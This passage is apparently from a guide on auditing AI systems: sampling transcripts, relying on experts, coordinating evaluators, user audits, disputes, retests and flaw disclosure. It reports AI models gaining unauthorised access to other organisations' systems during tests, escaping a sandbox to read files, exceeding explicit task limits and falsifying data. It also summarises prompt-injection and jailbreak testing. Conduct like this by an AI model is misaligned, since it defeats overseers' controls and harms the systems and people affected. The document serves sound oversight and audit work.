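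The auditors and the company agreed to examine a narrow question, whether pymetrics kept its promise to reject any model that broke the four-fifths rule (an impact ratio below 0.8). The auditors examined the source code and ran their own tests of it. They checked whether the bias test worked correctly, whether the models used applicants' race or gender directly, and whether an employee could bypass the safeguards by mistake or on purpose. Pymetrics passed, with some minor reservations.

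This was a better basis for an opinion than rereading pymetrics's own bias reports would have been. A bug in the code that calculates selection rates may put the same mistake in every report, and an auditor who looks only at the reports could easily miss it. An auditor of the coding agent could similarly test the software that records and scores the transcripts, including whether it detects when the agent deletes a file outside the test folder.

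Critics also objected that Pymetrics paid for the audit and that four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company. The auditors did not examine whether the games predict who will do a job well, which may matter more to a rejected applicant than whether the code follows the four-fifths rule.

The payment and shared authorship justify caution, even though the university team had agreed terms to protect its independence. The narrow scope is easier to defend, provided nobody advertises the result as proof that the tool is fair. The audit was possible only because the company let the auditors read its code, but they could have accepted that help and still written up the findings alone.

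### Regrading 60 of the 5,000 transcripts

In the invented example, the auditor has decided that the in-house graders are competent enough for their work to be worth checking. It now needs to find out how often they were wrong:

1. The developer provides a list of every test run, including crashed and discarded ones, and the auditor compares the number with the computer logs.
2. The auditor draws 60 transcripts at random from the finished list. The developer doesn't know in advance which ones it will choose.
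3. Two of the auditor's staff regrade each transcript using the original scoring guide, without seeing the original grade.
4. A third person examines any disagreement, because the auditor's staff can make mistakes too.

At ten minutes each, 60 transcripts take each grader ten hours. Suppose that the auditor agrees with all 60 original grades. The method that bounds an agent's failure rate after a clean run of tests also bounds the graders' error rate:

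*upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%*

The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the in-house team misgraded at most about 4.9% of the transcripts, which could still mean about 240 out of 5,000.

If the auditor finds two mistakes, the bound is the error rate *p* at which there would be only a 5% chance of finding two or fewer:

*(1 − p)⁶⁰ + 60p(1 − p)⁵⁹ + 1,770p²(1 − p)⁵⁸ = 0.05*

The solution is about 10.1%. The best single estimate is 2 ÷ 60, or 3.3%, but the true rate could plausibly be three times that.

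| Transcripts regraded | Mistakes found | Upper bound on the error rate (95% confidence) | Equivalent number out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% | About 240 |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% | About 380 |
| 60 | 2 | 10.1% | About 500 |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | About 250 |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% | About 50 |

To lower the bound to 1%, the auditor would have to regrade about 299 transcripts and find no mistakes, which would take each grader about 50 hours. The auditor should decide before starting how many mistakes it will tolerate and when it will take a larger sample. If it kept adding transcripts until the result looked good, it could no longer claim 95% confidence.

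Whether 4.9% is good enough depends on the claim. Suppose the in-house team reported that the agent deleted files without asking in ten of the 5,000 runs. If the graders had missed another 240 deletions, the true number would be 250, or 25 times the reported one, and a sample of 60 runs with no grading errors couldn't rule that out with 95% confidence. A random sample of all the runs is therefore a poor way to check for rare failures.

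The auditor can do better by sampling from the runs where failures would be. If a simple search shows that the agent used a delete command in only 400 runs, the auditor can draw its 60 transcripts from those. If it finds no grading mistakes in the 60, it could say that the team misgraded at most about 20 of the 400. It could also read all 400 in about 67 hours. The search needs testing too, since the agent might have deleted files in a way the search misses.

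Regrading the transcripts on a list cannot reveal problems in transcripts the list leaves out. Anthropic ran into this problem in 2026, when it looked for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought the model might have had internet access, and found three incidents. The search that chose those transcripts had missed a set, which staff discovered in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. They found a fourth incident in that set.

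An auditor could have regraded a sample of the original 141,000 transcripts, agreed with every grade, and never learned of the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these, which its Claude model examined more closely, finding the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents again is some evidence that the wider search worked, though it might still miss a different kind of incident. The coding agent's auditor can check for missing transcripts by comparing the developer's list with records the graders don't control, such as bills for computing time.

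Missing tests are hard to notice because they leave no gap in the logs. If the in-house team never tested for passwords in public code, the auditor has to write that test, even if the team graded its other tests accurately.

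## Working with specialists, other evaluators and affected people

The auditor of the hypothetical coding agent has to know how thieves look for leaked passwords in order to write a test for them. For example, thieves may search old versions of a file for passwords that were deleted from the latest one. An auditor who doesn't know this can hire a security specialist, but will then be responsible for work they can't fully check.

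### Relying on an expert

Financial auditors have the same problem when a company's accounts depend on knowledge outside accounting, such as an estimate of how much oil is in a field. The international rules for using experts in these cases are in ISA 620, and the British version is the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 620* (2019). An auditor may accept an expert's findings as evidence if the work is adequate, but the auditor remains solely responsible for the audit opinion. The auditor has to understand the expert's field well enough to define the work and judge the result, but doesn't have to be able to do the expert's job.

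These rules cover only experts who work for the auditor. If the company hired a specialist to help prepare its accounts, that person is "management's expert", and a different standard applies. Likewise, a security consultant who helped build the coding agent's password filter would be the developer's expert.

For the coding agent, the lead auditor could follow ISA 620 in five steps:

1. Define the question. "Is the agent secure?" is too broad. A specialist can answer "Do any of the 200 code repositories that the agent published in testing contain a working password, in any version of any file?"
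2. Check competence and independence. A well-known firm may send someone the auditor has never worked with, so the auditor should check both the firm and the person.
3. Agree the method in writing, including who does what, when they will talk, what form the specialist's report will take and what must stay confidential.
4. Assess the result. The auditor asks whether the findings fit the other evidence, whether the assumptions are reasonable and whether the data were complete. If the specialist received only 180 of the 200 repositories, the answer covers only those 180.
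5. Keep responsibility for the conclusion. If the work isn't good enough, the auditor agrees further work with the specialist or runs other checks itself.

The auditor can also test the specialist directly. Suppose an engineer hides 20 fake passwords in the repositories and the specialist finds 18 of them, or 90%, along with nine real ones. Then

*estimated number of real passwords = real passwords found ÷ share of planted passwords found = 9 ÷ 0.9 = 10*

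The specialist has probably missed about one. If the planted passwords were easier to find than the real ones, the specialist has missed more.

Under ISA 620, an auditor may need to do more checks on an expert when the work involves complex judgement, is central to the audit, or comes from an expert the auditor hasn't used before. All three conditions would apply to many AI auditors hiring a red-teamer for the first time. The IAASB (2026), which writes the international auditing standards, has amended ISA 620 to fit a new ethics code on judging outside experts, but AI auditors have no binding code of this kind.

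Under ISO 19011, ISO's general auditing guideline, technical experts work under an auditor's direction and don't act as auditors. The security specialist would therefore report which passwords the agent leaked and how easily a thief could use them, and the lead auditor would decide whether the agent met the criteria.

An AI audit report should name its specialists, or at least describe their qualifications, and state that the lead auditor is still responsible. In financial auditing, ISA 620 generally forbids an auditor to mention an expert in a report with a clean opinion, presumably so that readers don't think the expert shares responsibility. That rule doesn't suit AI auditing, which is too new for readers to assume that the auditor picked a good specialist.

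### Matching the development team role for role

The mathematician Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that audit teams should match development teams role for role. He has a point, because people who have done a job know its shortcuts, and a general auditor may not think to ask about them.

The cost is high, though. In an invented example, the coding agent's development team has 12 roles and each auditor costs $2,500 a day. Twelve auditors for all 40 days would cost $1.2 million, twice the top of the estimated range for an AAL-1 audit. A core team of three for 40 days, plus five specialists for four days each, would cost $350,000. Desai warns that if assurance becomes too expensive for smaller firms, there will be gaps across the market.

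Even a rich developer might not find 12 suitable people. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the right skills for the strictest audit schemes that legislators are considering. A bill in Massachusetts would require outside evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months, as well as yearly compliance audits. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a federal bill under which the government would do some of the work until there are enough private auditors.

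A small core team that brings in specialists for a few days each is therefore a better default. Chiodo's rule still works well as a checklist. The lead auditor can list every role on the development team, write down who on the audit side can question the person doing it, and report any role that nobody could examine.

### What public audit offices do

National audit offices, which check how governments spend money and run services, have had to audit algorithms with staff who are mostly not AI specialists. The offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom pooled their methods in *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, a white paper first published in 2020. It comes with a spreadsheet that matches audit questions to the people likely to know the answers, such as the product owner, the developers and the users. Auditors can use it to interview people in every role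 without needing someone on their own team with the same expertise.

According to the white paper, auditors should understand the principles of machine learning and be able to read common programming languages. They start with the documents and can then read the code, repeat part of the training or test the model on their own data.

The offices also warn that developers often focus on improving one performance number and neglect fairness and transparency. They add that agencies without their own experts buy systems from consultants and may end up unable to maintain or explain them.

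In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit published *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*. Its auditors looked at governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT controls such as who can log in, and they considered ethics throughout. Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements.

One of the six was a police system that predicts where and when crime is likely, which the police had not checked for bias. Another assesses the quality of passport photographs. The agency responsible had outsourced the system's development and couldn't itself verify how well it worked.

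The auditors didn't need the development teams' expertise to find these problems, since anyone can notice a missing bias check by asking for it. But the fact that the police never checked for bias doesn't show that the system is biased, and measuring any bias would probably take a specialist. The two-thirds failure rate also isn't an estimate for the whole Dutch government, because the Court of Audit chose algorithms that have a substantial effect on people or businesses.

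Private auditors can copy these methods more easily than they can get the powers that support them. The Court of Audit has a legal right to government records, while the coding agent's auditor depends on its contract for access.

### Several evaluators of one model

Developers of frontier models usually bring in several specialist evaluators instead of one general auditor, with good reason. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) describes how her team sorted hundreds of assessment methods by scope and independence, and argues that no single method works alone.

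A system card, the developer's public report on a model's testing, usually names the outside evaluators. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives unusually useful detail on what three of them tested.

| Evaluator | Subject | Version and conditions | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Hidden instructions in files or web pages that could hijack the agent | Version with safeguards on; 1,810 selected attacks | An estimated 8.5% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, against 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol |
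| SecureBio | Biological knowledge and tasks | Several versions, including one without trained refusals; safety filters off for capability tests | Its highest scores yet on two knowledge tests, but a lower score than GPT-5.6 Sol on another |
| Irregular | Hacking | Isolated environment without public internet access | In its main set of tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol; no successful attacks on fully hardened targets |

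According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra sometimes went beyond its task, even when the instructions made the limits explicit, including by carrying out simulated attacks on the software supply chain. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, though Apollo's other results were more mixed.

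These findings are about different questions, so a customer can't combine them into one verdict. For someone who wants a coding agent to read web pages, Gray Swan's result is the most relevant. It suggests a large improvement, but an attacker who can keep trying will still sometimes succeed.

Irregular's result seems to conflict with OpenAI's in-house tests, in which Astra broke into a hardened operating system and a widely used browser. Both results could be correct. OpenAI gave the model web access, up to 64 helper agents and a total of 41 hours on the browser, while Irregular's tests had no public internet access. OpenAI and Irregular may also have meant different things by "hardened". The difference matters because OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", its highest level of hacking capability, and success against hardened targets is part of the definition. A reader who saw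 only Irregular's result might have put the model a level lower.

Evaluators sometimes can't be sure which model they are testing. In June 2026, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Fable refused some of their test prompts, and its safeguards sent others to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench test, the fallback rate was 100%, so anyone who published that score as Fable's was at least partly measuring Opus.

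Other outsiders review a developer's reporting without testing the model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google on transparency and verifiability. This kind of review is inexpensive and needs no special access, but it can't reveal a failure that the developer left out of the card.

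### A shared list, staggered access and separate results

Most of these difficulties are easier to handle if the evaluators agree on a scope list before they start. The list should name the exact build and settings as well as the subject. For the coding agent, a hypothetical list might look like this.

| Evaluator | Claim | Build and settings | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security firm | The agent doesn't publish working passwords | Build 41, with the password filter on and then off | Weeks 2–3 |
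| Government institute | The agent won't help users break into other people's computers | Build 41, with refusals on and then off | Weeks 3–4 |
| Lead auditor | The agent asks before deleting files, and doesn't publish working passwords | Build 41, with customers' default settings | Weeks 4–5 |
| Nobody | Two agents working together still ask before deleting files | Not tested | None |

Giving outside teams access one at a time helps because the developer's engineers would struggle to set up three teams at once. The first team will also run into most of the problems with logins and broken tools, so the later teams lose less time. The drawback is that the developer may fix a flaw between one team's tests and the next, so the second team reports that the flaw doesn't exist and the two teams seem to disagree. To avoid this, the developer should keep the tested build unchanged until every team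 has finished and put any fixes in the next one.

All three evaluators should file their results, ideally with somebody who isn't testing the agent, before they see anyone else's. If they talk earlier, they may start looking in the same places, which would make any agreement between them weaker evidence.

Separate results also make it possible to estimate what everyone missed. Suppose the security firm finds 12 ways to make the agent leak passwords and the lead auditor finds ten, six of which are the same. If the two searched independently and every flaw was equally easy to find,

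*estimated total = (flaws found by the firm × flaws found by the auditor) ÷ flaws found by both = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20*

Together the teams have found 16 different flaws, and the overlap between their findings suggests that about four remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. For software, the estimate is usually too low, because some flaws are easy for everyone to find. If the teams compare notes halfway through, the estimate falls further, because both teams then find more of the same flaws.

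Evaluators should make an exception for urgent dangers. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an outside testing partner had seen the company's Mythos 5.1 model exploit a weakness in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. Any other team using the same sandbox would want to know immediately, because the model might be able to read the answers to that team's private tests. The evaluator that finds such a problem should also write down its own severity rating before hearing the developer's.

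### Government institutes and the US testing centre

Government testers may have the advantage over private ones of knowing classified details about weapons and cyberattacks and not needing the developer's fees. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023 in areas critical to national security and public safety.

Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had already updated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. These agreements let it test models before and after release. It has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

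By the autumn, CAISSI's independence was in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI.

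Two former government officials, who did not want to be named, told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 8 November 2026). CAISSI had no permanent leader, after one director lost the job within days in April and the next resigned within months. It had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's.

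Critics fear that officials could alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, leaving the centre able to run more tests but less free to report bad results.

Neither news report contains evidence that anyone has changed a finding. But the White House wants American companies to lead the world in AI, so it has a reason to dislike results that would delay one of their models. I worry more about the lack of publication than the new reporting line, because outsiders can't check unpublished reports for softened findings.

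An auditor who receives a CAISSI result should treat it like any other expert's work and also ask who was able to edit it.

### What users and workers notice

Experts test for the failures they can imagine. For *End-User Audits* (2022), Michelle Lam and colleagues at Stanford tried letting ordinary users lead, asking 17 people without technical training to audit a widely used model that scores online comments for toxicity.

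Grading thousands of comments by hand would take too long, so each participant graded a small number. The researchers' software then used the opinions of people who had labelled the model's training data to predict how that participant would grade the rest, and showed where the participant and the model would probably disagree. The participants reviewed those comments and wrote reports on the problems they found.

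They rediscovered faults that formal audits had already identified and found some that had received little attention. The model often missed hatred expressed without obvious insults. It also penalised reclaimed slurs that members of marginalised groups use among themselves, which someone outside those groups could easily fail to test for.

The study is good evidence that users can find new things to test. Seventeen people can't establish how common a fault is, but an expert can then measure how often each failure happens. The software's predictions about the participants' opinions could be wrong, and a participant who disagrees with the model hasn't proved the model wrong.

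Workers may notice failures years before an organisation admits to them. From 1999, the UK Post Office used accounting software called Horizon that sometimes showed money missing from a branch when none was. The people who ran the branches complained, and many later recalled being told that nobody else had the problem. Courts convicted more than 900 of them in cases linked to the scandal. In 2019, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause such shortfalls. Horizon wasn't AI, but the case shows why AI auditors should read all the complaints together themselves instead of relying on the company's summary.

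An expert would test whether the coding agent asks before deleting a file. A regular user might point out that it asks 50 times a day, so everyone clicks "yes" without reading. The agent would pass the expert's test, but the safeguard would still be nearly useless. The auditor should also talk to people who never chose to use the agent, such as the night-shift engineer who has to repair whatever it breaks.

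### Recruiting, paying and protecting participants

Who takes part matters more than how many. If a given share of people would notice a problem, then

*chance that at least one participant notices = 1 − (1 − share who would notice)^(number of participants)*

With 17 participants picked at random, a problem that 10% of people would notice has an 83% chance of coming up. If only 2% would notice it, the chance falls to 29%. For example, the agent's warning before it deletes a file might not work with the screen readers that blind programmers use. A random group of 17 customers may well include no blind programmers, so the auditor should invite two or three directly.

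The auditor should recruit affected people itself, because the developer would be tempted to suggest happy customers. The auditor can approach user groups, trade unions, people who have complained and customers who have stopped using the product.

Participants should be paid for their time, whatever they find, because a bonus for each failure would encourage them to report lots of trivial ones. They can suggest tests that the experts hadn't thought of, and paying them is cheap. Fifteen people working six hours each at $75 an hour would cost $6,750, or 1.5% of a $450,000 audit fee.

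Participants also need protection. They should work with invented files and passwords, so that a failure doesn't harm them or their employers. The developer should promise in writing not to sue them or close their accounts for anything they do within the rules of the test. Neither the developer nor a participant's employer should learn who said what, particularly if the employer has just spent a lot of money on the agent. If the work involves abusive or violent material, as it did in the toxicity study, people should know beforehand and be able to stop without losing pay.

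Finally, the auditor should tell participants what it did about each problem they raised. If it decided not to test one, it should explain why, since participants may know something that would change the decision.

### Recording disagreement among experts

The more people an auditor consults, the more often they will disagree. Under international standards, a financial auditor can't date its report until the team has resolved its differences of opinion. That works when there is an accepted way to settle the question. In AI there often isn't, and a similar rule could push a worried specialist into accepting vague wording so that the report can go out on time.

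A better rule for AI audits has four parts:

1. Before any discussion, each expert writes down a conclusion, how confident they are and what evidence would change their mind.
2. The lead auditor works out what the disagreement is about. If it is about facts, someone runs a test. If it is about what counts as a failure, the auditor goes back to the written criteria.
3. If the experts still disagree by an agreed date, the lead auditor decides and explains the decision in the report.
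4. The report includes the other view, in words that the expert who holds it has approved.

When specialists' estimates differ, the lead auditor should report each one with the reasons for it instead of simply averaging them. If one specialist thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent will leak a customer's password within a year and another thinks it is 20%, a reader would learn less from the average of 10.5%, which neither specialist believes.

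The Astra system card includes both good and less helpful reporting. SecureBio tested whether the model could get around the screening of DNA orders, and one response received full marks, the first SecureBio had seen. SecureBio's own experts then doubted that the response would be efficient or reliable in practice. OpenAI published both the score and the doubts, so readers can see that the result is uncertain. For three new biology tests, though, OpenAI set its thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts and gave each threshold as a single number. The range of the experts' answers would have helped readers judge whether a score just below the threshold was reassuring.

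In the invented audit, suppose the security firm counts a password in a private code repository as a leak because contractors can read it, while the lead auditor's own engineer doesn't count it because the public can't see it. No test can settle which definition is right, so if the written criteria don't settle it either, the report should give the number of leaks under both.

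## Agreeing findings, fixing problems and publishing the report

Once the outside experts have written down what they found and where they disagree, the developer needs a chance to reply, because outsiders make factual mistakes and only the developer can fix the product. But the developer can also use its comments to push for kinder wording, so the two sides should agree before testing starts on what the in-house team may change at each step. The basic rule is that staff may correct facts and protect secrets but may not alter the conclusion.

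| Step | What the in-house team may change | What it may not change |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent warning: the auditor reports a serious danger the same day | How the company limits the danger, such as by switching off a feature | The auditor's first written account |
| Draft and factual check | Wrong numbers, dates and versions, if staff supply evidence | Accurate sentences that staff dislike |
| Severity rating | The facts behind the rating | The rating |
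| Management response: the fix, its owner and its date | All of it, since the company writes it | The finding it answers |
| Board committee | Nothing, though managers answer questions | What the directors receive |
| Fix | The product | The result for the version the auditor tested |
| Retest | The practical set-up | The choice and number of tests |
| Public summary | Secrets, with each removal marked | The conclusion, the ratings and the list of exclusions |
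| Closure | The evidence that the fix works | Who decides that the evidence is good enough |

Brundage and colleagues would let companies comment only at set points, to correct errors, add missing context and respond to preliminary conclusions. Without this limit, a company could keep objecting until the auditor gives in.

Each comment on the draft should quote a sentence, explain what is wrong with it and attach the evidence. The auditor then accepts or rejects the comment in writing. Suppose staff at the invented developer complain that "the agent frequently leaked passwords" is unfair. They haven't identified an error, but "frequently" is vague, so the auditor could replace it with the number of leaks. If they show that some of the passwords had already expired, the auditor has to correct that number.

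The developer and the auditor both need to see the severity scale before there are any results to rate. For the coding agent, "high" might mean a failure that could give a stranger access to a customer's systems under the agent's default settings. If the developer first sees the scale in week six, its staff will suspect that the auditor wrote it to fit the finding.

Internal audit is well placed to collect the comments and check that the board committee receives the same report the outside auditor wrote. The Institute of Internal Auditors (2024) requires internal auditors to communicate truthfully, and requires the head of internal audit to support them when they report results backed by evidence, whether good or bad.

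### Recording a dispute

In the invented audit, a security firm reports nine working passwords in the 200 code repositories that the agent published during testing. The developer proves that two had expired before the agent published them. Nobody disputes the other seven, each of which is in a different repository.

The auditor and the developer disagree about the rating. The auditor rates the finding high because anyone could have used the passwords. The developer wants "moderate" because it also offers a scanner that would have caught six of the seven. The auditor replies that the scanner is off by default.

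The report should print the finding, the developer's objection in its own words and the auditor's answer on the same page. A limit of perhaps 200 words each would stop either side from making its case at much greater length than the other. The auditor should also say what would change its mind, which in this case is a version with the scanner switched on by default. A customer who always runs the scanner might reasonably agree with the developer, but can do so only if the report includes the objection.

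Brundage and colleagues also want companies' objections in the final record, and suggest arbitration when the two sides still can't agree, as long as it doesn't delay the audit much. The contract should name the arbitrator, because searching for one in week seven would use up the remaining time. An arbitrator could decide whether a password had expired or whether a paragraph contains a trade secret, but shouldn't decide the rating, because the developer hired the auditor to make that judgement. When METR and Anthropic disagreed about an early-warning threshold, they didn't need an arbitrator because METR published its own view.

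A report that contains secrets needs different versions for different readers. Brundage and colleagues would give the full text to the board and the relevant executives, a lightly redacted version to other employees, and a summary to the public, with the auditor attesting that the summary is fair. Some details need to be withheld for longer than others. A description of how to make the coding agent leak a password is dangerous until customers have the fix, but useful to other developers afterwards, so its redaction should have an expiry date. A paragraph about how the developer protects its model weights may have to be withheld permanently.

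### Fixing, retesting and closing a finding

For each finding, the company should say in its management response whether it will fix the problem, limit the harm or accept the risk, and name the person responsible and a deadline. Deborah Raji said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that a good audit can still fail to produce accountability, because turning results into action takes a lot more work.

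The auditor then has to decide how large the retest should be, because a small one can find no problems by luck even if the builders have fixed nothing. The invented agent leaked a password in 7 of 200 repositories, or 3.5%. With 20 new repositories, the chance of seeing no leaks from an unfixed agent is 0.965²⁰, or about 49%. The auditor would need 85 repositories to bring that chance below 5%. With 200, it falls below 0.1%, and the auditor would also have a 97% chance of seeing at least one leak if the fix had only halved the rate.

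The retest should include new cases as well as the original ones. Builders who know which seven passwords the auditor found may write a fix that recognises only passwords of that type.

Many fixes will still be unfinished when the outside auditor leaves, so internal audit has to follow them up. Standard 15.2 of the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* requires internal auditors to confirm that management has carried out its action plans. At an AI developer, internal audit could keep a register listing each finding, its rating, the person responsible, the due date and the evidence that would close it. The engineer who wrote the fix can supply that evidence but can't close the finding. If a later build brings the problem back, internal audit reopens the old entry so the board can see that the first fix didn't last.

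The percentage of findings closed can mislead a board. A developer that has closed 19 of 20 findings may have left a password leak until last because it was the hardest to fix. Internal audit should report the oldest and most serious open findings by name.

When managers let the deadline for a fix pass, internal audit should treat this the same way as an explicit decision to accept the risk. Under Standard 11.5, if the head of internal audit thinks management has accepted more risk than the organisation tolerates, they must raise it with senior management and, if that doesn't resolve it, with the board, but they don't have to solve the problem themselves.

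### A serious finding just before release

Desai leaves it to the developer to decide whether a serious finding calls for more testing, a fix or limits on the release. This is normal in the United States, where Congress has not passed any of the bills that would let the government block a dangerous model. The developer needs to settle who will make that decision well before launch.

The head of the product is the wrong person to decide whether to release it, because they have an interest in the release going ahead. An external auditor with a veto would share responsibility for the release and might later have to judge the results of its own decision. Internal audit would have the same problem. The external auditor does have one strong power, which is to refuse to give a favourable conclusion or to let the company use its name.

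A workable rule is that an open finding with a high rating automatically stops the release, and only the independent board committee can lift the stop. The committee would have to give its reasons in writing and let the auditor publish them. The head of the model-governance team could also stop a release briefly, perhaps for five working days, while the auditor finishes rating a new finding. This works only if enough directors can be reached at short notice.

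There are reasonable objections to an automatic stop. The developer will fight harder over the severity rating because a stop would cost it a lot of money. If the new version replaces one that leaks even more passwords, delay leaves customers worse off. A fix that engineers write over a weekend may also break something else. These are good reasons to let the committee, but not the product team, lift the stop.

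The committee also has options besides approving or rejecting the release. If the hypothetical agent's customers published 10,000 repositories in the first week, about 350 would contain a working password at the rate found in the tests. Switching on the scanner for everyone might reduce that to about 50. Releasing the agent without the ability to publish code would reduce it to zero and still let customers use the rest of the product.

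Some reports will inevitably arrive after the launch. The White House commitments set no deadline for auditors, so a company could keep its promise and still release several models before it receives a report.

A late report is still useful if the company can change the product, though the developer can't honestly advertise that the product passed an audit before release. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can often correct it for every customer at once, but it can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Customers can use the report to decide whether to renew a contract or give the agent access to more sensitive files. The auditor can also compare the developer's predictions with what happened after release. If the in-house tests suggested one leak in 10,000 repositories and customers have reported 40, both the tests and the agent need attention.

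### The invented audit, week by week

| Week | What both sides do | The password finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree the claims, the severity scale, the arbitrator and the rule for stopping a release | None yet |
| 2–3 | The security firm tests build 41 | On day 13 the firm finds nine passwords and warns the developer within hours. The developer stops its own engineers' copies of the agent from publishing code, but leaves build 41 as it is for the other testers |
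| 4–5 | The lead auditor tests build 41; the builders prepare fixes for build 42 | The builders switch the scanner on by default in build 42 |
| 6 | The auditor sends its draft on Monday, and staff have until Friday to comment | The count drops from nine to seven. The developer asks for a "moderate" rating and the auditor keeps "high" |
| 7 | The developer writes its management response; the auditor retests | The auditor finds one leak in 200 new repositories |
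| 8 | The board committee questions both sides; the auditor signs its report | The finding stays open. The committee allows the release only without the ability to publish code |
| 9–10 | Internal audit checks the final build and takes over the register | Internal audit confirms that nobody can switch publishing back on |

The fix clearly helped, since the leak rate fell from 3.5% to 0.5%. But the one leak in week seven contradicts the claim that the agent doesn't publish working passwords. With only 200 repositories, the true rate could also plausibly be over 2%. The auditor should report both results and say that build 42 does not meet the criterion. The developer can also truthfully say that it caught most of the problem in four weeks.

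The timetable has almost no slack. If the security firm had found the passwords in week five, there would have been no time for a proper retest, which is a good reason to test the most dangerous claims first.

### Flaws found by people nobody hired

After the release, customers, students and independent researchers will keep finding problems, and many will have nowhere to report them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting a vulnerability and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. The policies most often covered problems that resemble ordinary security bugs. Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) was in scope 90% of the time, compared with 27% for jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and 17% for false statements by the model.

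Companies have an argument for this, since a security bug usually has a definite fix, whereas a model may keep making things up even after people report it. But if a researcher finds that an agent deletes files, that matters to customers whether or not it counts as a security bug.

Shayne Longpre of MIT and other researchers have spent about two years on proposals to improve how AI flaws are reported. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes how they first argued for legal protection for good-faith research and for a disclosure process that covers safety problems as well as security ones, then built a tool for reporting flaws. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviour that let a system violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, even if nobody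 has been harmed yet.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three let people report anonymously, and the number of questions ranged from seven to 53. Reporters want short forms because they are volunteers, while the engineers who receive the reports need to know which model, version and product to examine. The group's tool, FLARE-AI, therefore requires six answers and shows further questions only where they apply.

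FLARE-AI also helps when the same flaw affects several companies' models, as often happens. A researcher might want to tell a dozen organisations, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in the forms could take a day or more. FLARE-AI produces one report in a standard format that can go to all of them. When it launched in July 2026, though, it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. Developers including Anthropic and Google had advised on the design, which is a much smaller commitment than acting on reports.

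Legal protection for outside researchers has also improved somewhat. An earlier study described by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) found that none of seven leading developers fully protected these researchers, and that companies sometimes suspended the accounts of people who reported flaws. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard promise that its customers can adopt. Customers that adopt it agree not to sue good-faith researchers, to exempt them from some terms of service, and to support them if somebody else sues.

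The promise covers only systems owned or controlled by the company making it. If the invented coding agent ran on another company's model, a researcher could have a promise from only one of the two companies. CyberScoop notes that the US Justice Department said four years earlier that it would stop charging people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research, but it is less clear that this helps someone testing whether an agent behaves safely. Brundage and colleagues would protect researchers from account suspensions as well as lawsuits, provided they follow responsible disclosure.

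Developers have adopted parts of this unevenly. OpenAI (2026) opened a public programme in March that pays for reports of safety problems that aren't security bugs, including harmful actions by agents. The programme excludes jailbreaks, and it covers attacks that hijack an agent through hidden text only if they work at least half the time. This threshold keeps out unreliable reports, but it also excludes an attack that works 10% of the time, which would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. OpenAI may still consider other flaws case by case.

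In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic gave researchers a concrete way to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving biological, chemical or similar weapons, both companies required a confidentiality agreement with no end date and graded the reports themselves against criteria that researchers couldn't see. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence of a serious jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

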